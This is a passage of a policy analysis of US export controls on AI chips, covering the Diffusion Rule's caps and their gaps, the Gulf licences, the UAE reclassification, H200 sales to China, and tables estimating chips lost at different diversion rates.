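| The same, if its government gives security assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

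Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the same conversion for the country limit, roughly 50,000 high-end chips.

BIS justified the exception for small orders by saying they were well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models. That was true of any single order, since 1,700 H100s running for 100 days could complete about 1 percent of the operations used to train Grok 4. The safeguards were light. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), the buyer signed a statement that it was within its limit, and the seller sent BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. Sellers also had to notify BIS before any shipment of about 200 H100s. Distributors could not use the exception, and companies with the same ultimate parent shared one limit.

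Approved companies could have far more chips, but twice a year they had to report how many they had at each site. They had to vet staff, keep a chain of custody during shipping, report thefts within 30 days, and have either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Their server rooms could not have windows. Companies based outside the allied countries also needed an agreement between their government and the US government.

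BIS set the limits for these companies so that their clusters would be about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models. This is the nearest thing to an official tolerance level. BIS was thinking mainly of what the companies themselves could train, but anyone who took a company's entire cluster would also be a generation behind.

Large cloud companies from the United States and the 18 allies had proportional limits instead. They could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group, and no more than 25 percent in all such countries together. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with 4 million H100e could have put up to 280,000 in Malaysia.

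### How a cap limits the loss

The number of diverted chips is the diversion rate multiplied by the number of chips exposed to diversion. Even when nobody knows the rate, a government can still limit the number exposed. If a country may import 50,000 H100e, at most 50,000 can be diverted from it, whether or not its companies are honest.

In the Supermicro case, a cap would have stopped most of the Bangkok buyer's orders even if every auditor had believed the dummy servers were real. Epoch AI lists those orders at about 141,000 H100e, nearly three times what Thailand could have imported on ordinary licences through 2027.

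Small orders apparently did not count towards the Diffusion Rule's country caps, because BIS added up only the chips it had licensed and small orders needed no licence. Ten unrelated front companies in one country, each buying 1,700 H100s a year for three years, would have received 51,000, as many as the whole country could import under licence.

The other gap was that the country and company limits counted only installed chips, so a chip stopped counting once its owner had lost, damaged, moved or resold it. This makes sense for chips that burn out, but it would also have let a company replace diverted chips without exceeding its limit. For example, a company at its limit of 40,000 chips could report 5,000 lost each year and replace them. After three years, 15,000 chips would be missing, possibly in China. The twice-yearly reports would have shown the losses, but BIS would have had to act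 on them. A cap puts a firm limit on diversion only if it counts every chip delivered.

### The rule's withdrawal

In May 2025, just as companies were due to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes that BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with the countries it ranked below the closest allies.

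The worldwide licence requirement remained in the regulations but was not enforced, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). Countries such as Malaysia and Thailand no longer had a limit on the number of chips exposed to diversion. BIS had removed the caps without showing that the diversion rate was low, at a time when the alleged Supermicro scheme was at its height.

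The withdrawal also caused confusion about sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Greenberg Traurig points out that the licence requirement for these sales never lapsed. But according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the announcement created an opening for them that lasted until BIS issued guidance at the end of May 2026. Nobody has said how many chips were sold this way. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using those chips or suppliers to stop servicing them, so in practice the government accepted a loss of unknown size.

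### Licences for the Gulf

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42, a state-backed AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is up to 87,500 H100e for each company. The administration had already dropped the Diffusion Rule's caps, but its first big decision about the Gulf allowed a similar amount, above the rule's basic country limit and below the 100,000 H100e that an approved company could have had in one country by the end of 2025.

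The US licensed far fewer chips than the buyers wanted. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year and that Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years. The licences came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and officials reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. Critics in Congress pointed to the UAE's relationship with China, and G42 has reported ties to Huawei.

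On 14 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into the same export-control group as longstanding NATO allies. Emirati companies no longer needed licences for AI chips, which also ended the security conditions attached to those licences. By then G42 had received only a first batch of the chips approved in November.

The change increased the number of chips exposed and probably the share that will be diverted. Suppose that under the licence G42 would have diverted 1.5 percent of 87,500 H100e, or about 1,300. If it now buys the 100,000 Blackwells a year it once asked for (250,000 H100e) and the rate rises to 5 percent, it would divert 12,500 H100e a year. Both rates are invented, and there is no public evidence that G42 has diverted any chips. A large state-backed company also has more to lose than a shell company in Bangkok. But the government has given up the reports it could have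 used to see whether the rate was rising. The Chip Security Act could restore some checks.

Just Security adds that the licence conditions included limits on remote use by Chinese customers. The remote-access rule of November 2026 probably restores part of that protection, though it keeps an exception for pre-approved entities in the UAE.

### Licensed H200 sales to China

The January 2026 rule lets exporters apply for licences to sell chips to China if the chips have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, do not. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the rule to add about 100 licence applications a year.

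Unlike the caps in the Diffusion Rule, the limit of half of US volume applies to each product separately and rises with American sales. It therefore keeps China's supply of a given chip below that of the United States without setting a fixed number. Because the limit doesn't count the Blackwells that American companies buy, China's share of all new computing power would be much smaller than the limit suggests.

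Chipmakers had approval to sell roughly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers. To ship them all, they would need to have sold at least 1.76 million of the same products to American customers. Even if every approved chip is an H200, the approvals amount to 880,000 H100e, a third more than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled into China through 2025.

It is much less clear how many of these chips have arrived. Some of the resistance came from China. On the day BIS released the rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had said China was rejecting the H200.

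The official reasons were largely economic. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes President Trump as saying that the policy would support jobs and manufacturing and "benefit American taxpayers". According to JD Supra, Trump had announced in December 2025 that the government would take a 25 percent fee on the sales. At $31,000 per chip, the fee on 880,000 chips would be about $6.8 billion, or 29 times BIS's 2026 budget. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in a press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

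The Institute for Progress warned of delays to American orders. The other main criticism is that these chips help China whether or not anyone diverts them.

### What legal sales do to smuggling

A legal supply should reduce the smuggling of the same chip, because a Chinese company that can get a licensed H200 has little reason to buy a smuggled one. A licensed H200 would cost about $39,000, based on a price of $31,000 plus a 25 percent fee. A smuggled one would cost 1.5 to 2 times the original price, or $46,500 to $62,000, and come without a warranty.

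Smugglers have good reason to concentrate on newer chips such as Blackwells. If a B200 costs $40,000 abroad and smugglers sell it in China for twice that, the buyer pays $32,000 per H100e, which is still less than for a licensed H200. Some evidence suggests that smugglers are concentrating on Blackwells. In May 2026, four months after the rule took effect, Taiwan's Coast Guard seized 56 smuggled servers in a case involving B300s. Military buyers who could not get a licence would also still need smugglers.

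Legal sales also reduce the harm from each additional smuggled chip, at least when harm means helping China catch up. China had about 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the earlier formula implies that another 100,000 smuggled H100e would have saved Chinese developers about 20 days. If all 880,000 licensed chips arrived first, the same shipment would save them about 14 days.

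But the licensed chips would save about five months, nearly as much as all the smuggling through 2025. A government could truthfully report that smuggling had become less frequent and less harmful while China's computing power grew faster than before.

Licensed sales make detection harder too. Until 2026, an H200 in a Chinese data centre was almost certainly there illegally. Now an investigator needs the chip's serial number and the licence records to tell whether it is there legally, and a smuggler can pass off an illegal H200 as a licensed one.

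### Limits on renting and the AI Overwatch Act

The remote-access rule also tolerates some Chinese use, since a data centre can rent about 750 H100s to Chinese companies before its chip suppliers need a licence. That is less than half the Diffusion Rule's small-order limit, even though rented chips are easier to take back. As with small orders, the limit's effect depends on how easily a customer can split its demand. A Chinese developer that wanted 100,000 H100e would need about 133 separate data centres, and it could not easily use them as one cluster for a large training run because BIS counts linked data centres together. The limit is therefore more effective against training frontier models than against running finished ones.

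The same rule required licences for Malaysia and four other countries, restoring some of the control over them that BIS had given up in May 2025.

The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in such decisions. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill in December 2025, and the committee approved it the next month. The bill would treat exports of advanced chips to China and other adversaries much like arms sales. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress before approving an export, and Congress would have 30 days to block it by joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, so a determined administration could usually proceed with the export. Congress would learn the size of each sale from the notices, but the bill would not set a tolerable rate of diversion.

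### What each decision puts at risk

The table shows how many H100e would be lost at three diversion rates. The last column gives the rate at which the loss reaches 10,000 H100e, roughly the threshold CNAS used in 2023 for a large training cluster.

| Decision | Exposed (H100e) | 1% diverted | 5% diverted | 100% diverted | Rate that loses 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule: one buyer's small orders, per year | 1,700 | 17 | 85 | 1,700 | none |
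| Diffusion Rule: one country's licences through 2027 | 50,000 | 500 | 2,500 | 50,000 | 20% |
| Diffusion Rule: one approved company in one country, 2027 | 320,000 | 3,200 | 16,000 | 320,000 | 3.1% |
| Gulf licences, both companies | 175,000 | 1,750 | 8,750 | 175,000 | 5.7% |
| 2026 UAE rule, if G42 buys 100,000 Blackwells a year | 250,000 a year | 2,500 | 12,500 | 250,000 | 4% |
| H200 approvals for China | 880,000 | 8,800 | 44,000 | 880,000 | 1.1% |

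The UAE row is only an illustration, because the 2026 rule sets no limit. The H200 row is misleading in one respect. Diversion there means that an approved Chinese buyer passes the chips to a forbidden one, so China has the chips even if the diversion rate is zero. If every approved H200 arrived and stayed with its approved buyer, China would gain five times as much computing power as it would by obtaining every chip licensed to G42 and Humain.

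A government with a fixed tolerance for diversion would impose the strictest safeguards where the most chips were at risk. The Diffusion Rule roughly did this. It required a signed statement for 1,700 chips, and guards, audits and staff vetting for 320,000. Later decisions do not follow this pattern. The UAE now has no limit and none of the licence conditions, and the largest number of chips went to the country where BIS is least able to check on them.

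The H200 rule is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the controls. BIS reviews a Chinese company's application for H200s in Shanghai case by case, but presumes that it should refuse the same chips to the company's subsidiary in Malaysia, even though American officials have much better access to the site there. One practical explanation is that chips for China have to be exported from the United States, where a laboratory can test them and the government can more easily collect its fee.

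### Reasons other than security

All of these decisions also had commercial or diplomatic aims. Even the Biden administration, which imposed the strictest caps, wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails", according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Such aims can be a legitimate reason to accept more diversion, because in the break-even formula they raise b, the benefit of a chip that stays with its lawful user.

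The H200 approvals even suggest a rough dollar figure for the harm from each chip. If the government counted the whole $31,000 sale as a benefit to the United States, it was acting as if an H200 sold to an approved Chinese buyer did at most $31,000 of harm. A smuggled H200 may do more, because its user is unknown. But if officials applied the same figure to smuggled chips and put b at $10,000, they would accept a diversion rate of up to 24 percent. Hardly anyone in the debate defends a rate that high. Either officials believe approved buyers are far less dangerous than smugglers' customers, or they expect large strategic gains from keeping Chinese developers on American chips, or they did not weigh the two policies against each other.

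The UAE decision is the hardest to explain on security grounds. Within eight months, G42 went from being allowed 35,000 chips with conditions to unlimited chips without conditions. The risks had not obviously fallen. Iran had attacked data centres in the Gulf in the meantime, and Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments or visible concessions on relations with China. Just Security suggests that the administration wanted to revive stalled investment deals and reward a supporter in the war with Iran. It also notes that the UAE's national security adviser had paid half a billion dollars for part of a cryptocurrency business founded by the Trump family and the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy, though this does not prove that the payment affected the decision. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become mostly American-owned, which would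 give Washington more power over it, but the licences ended before the promise was kept.
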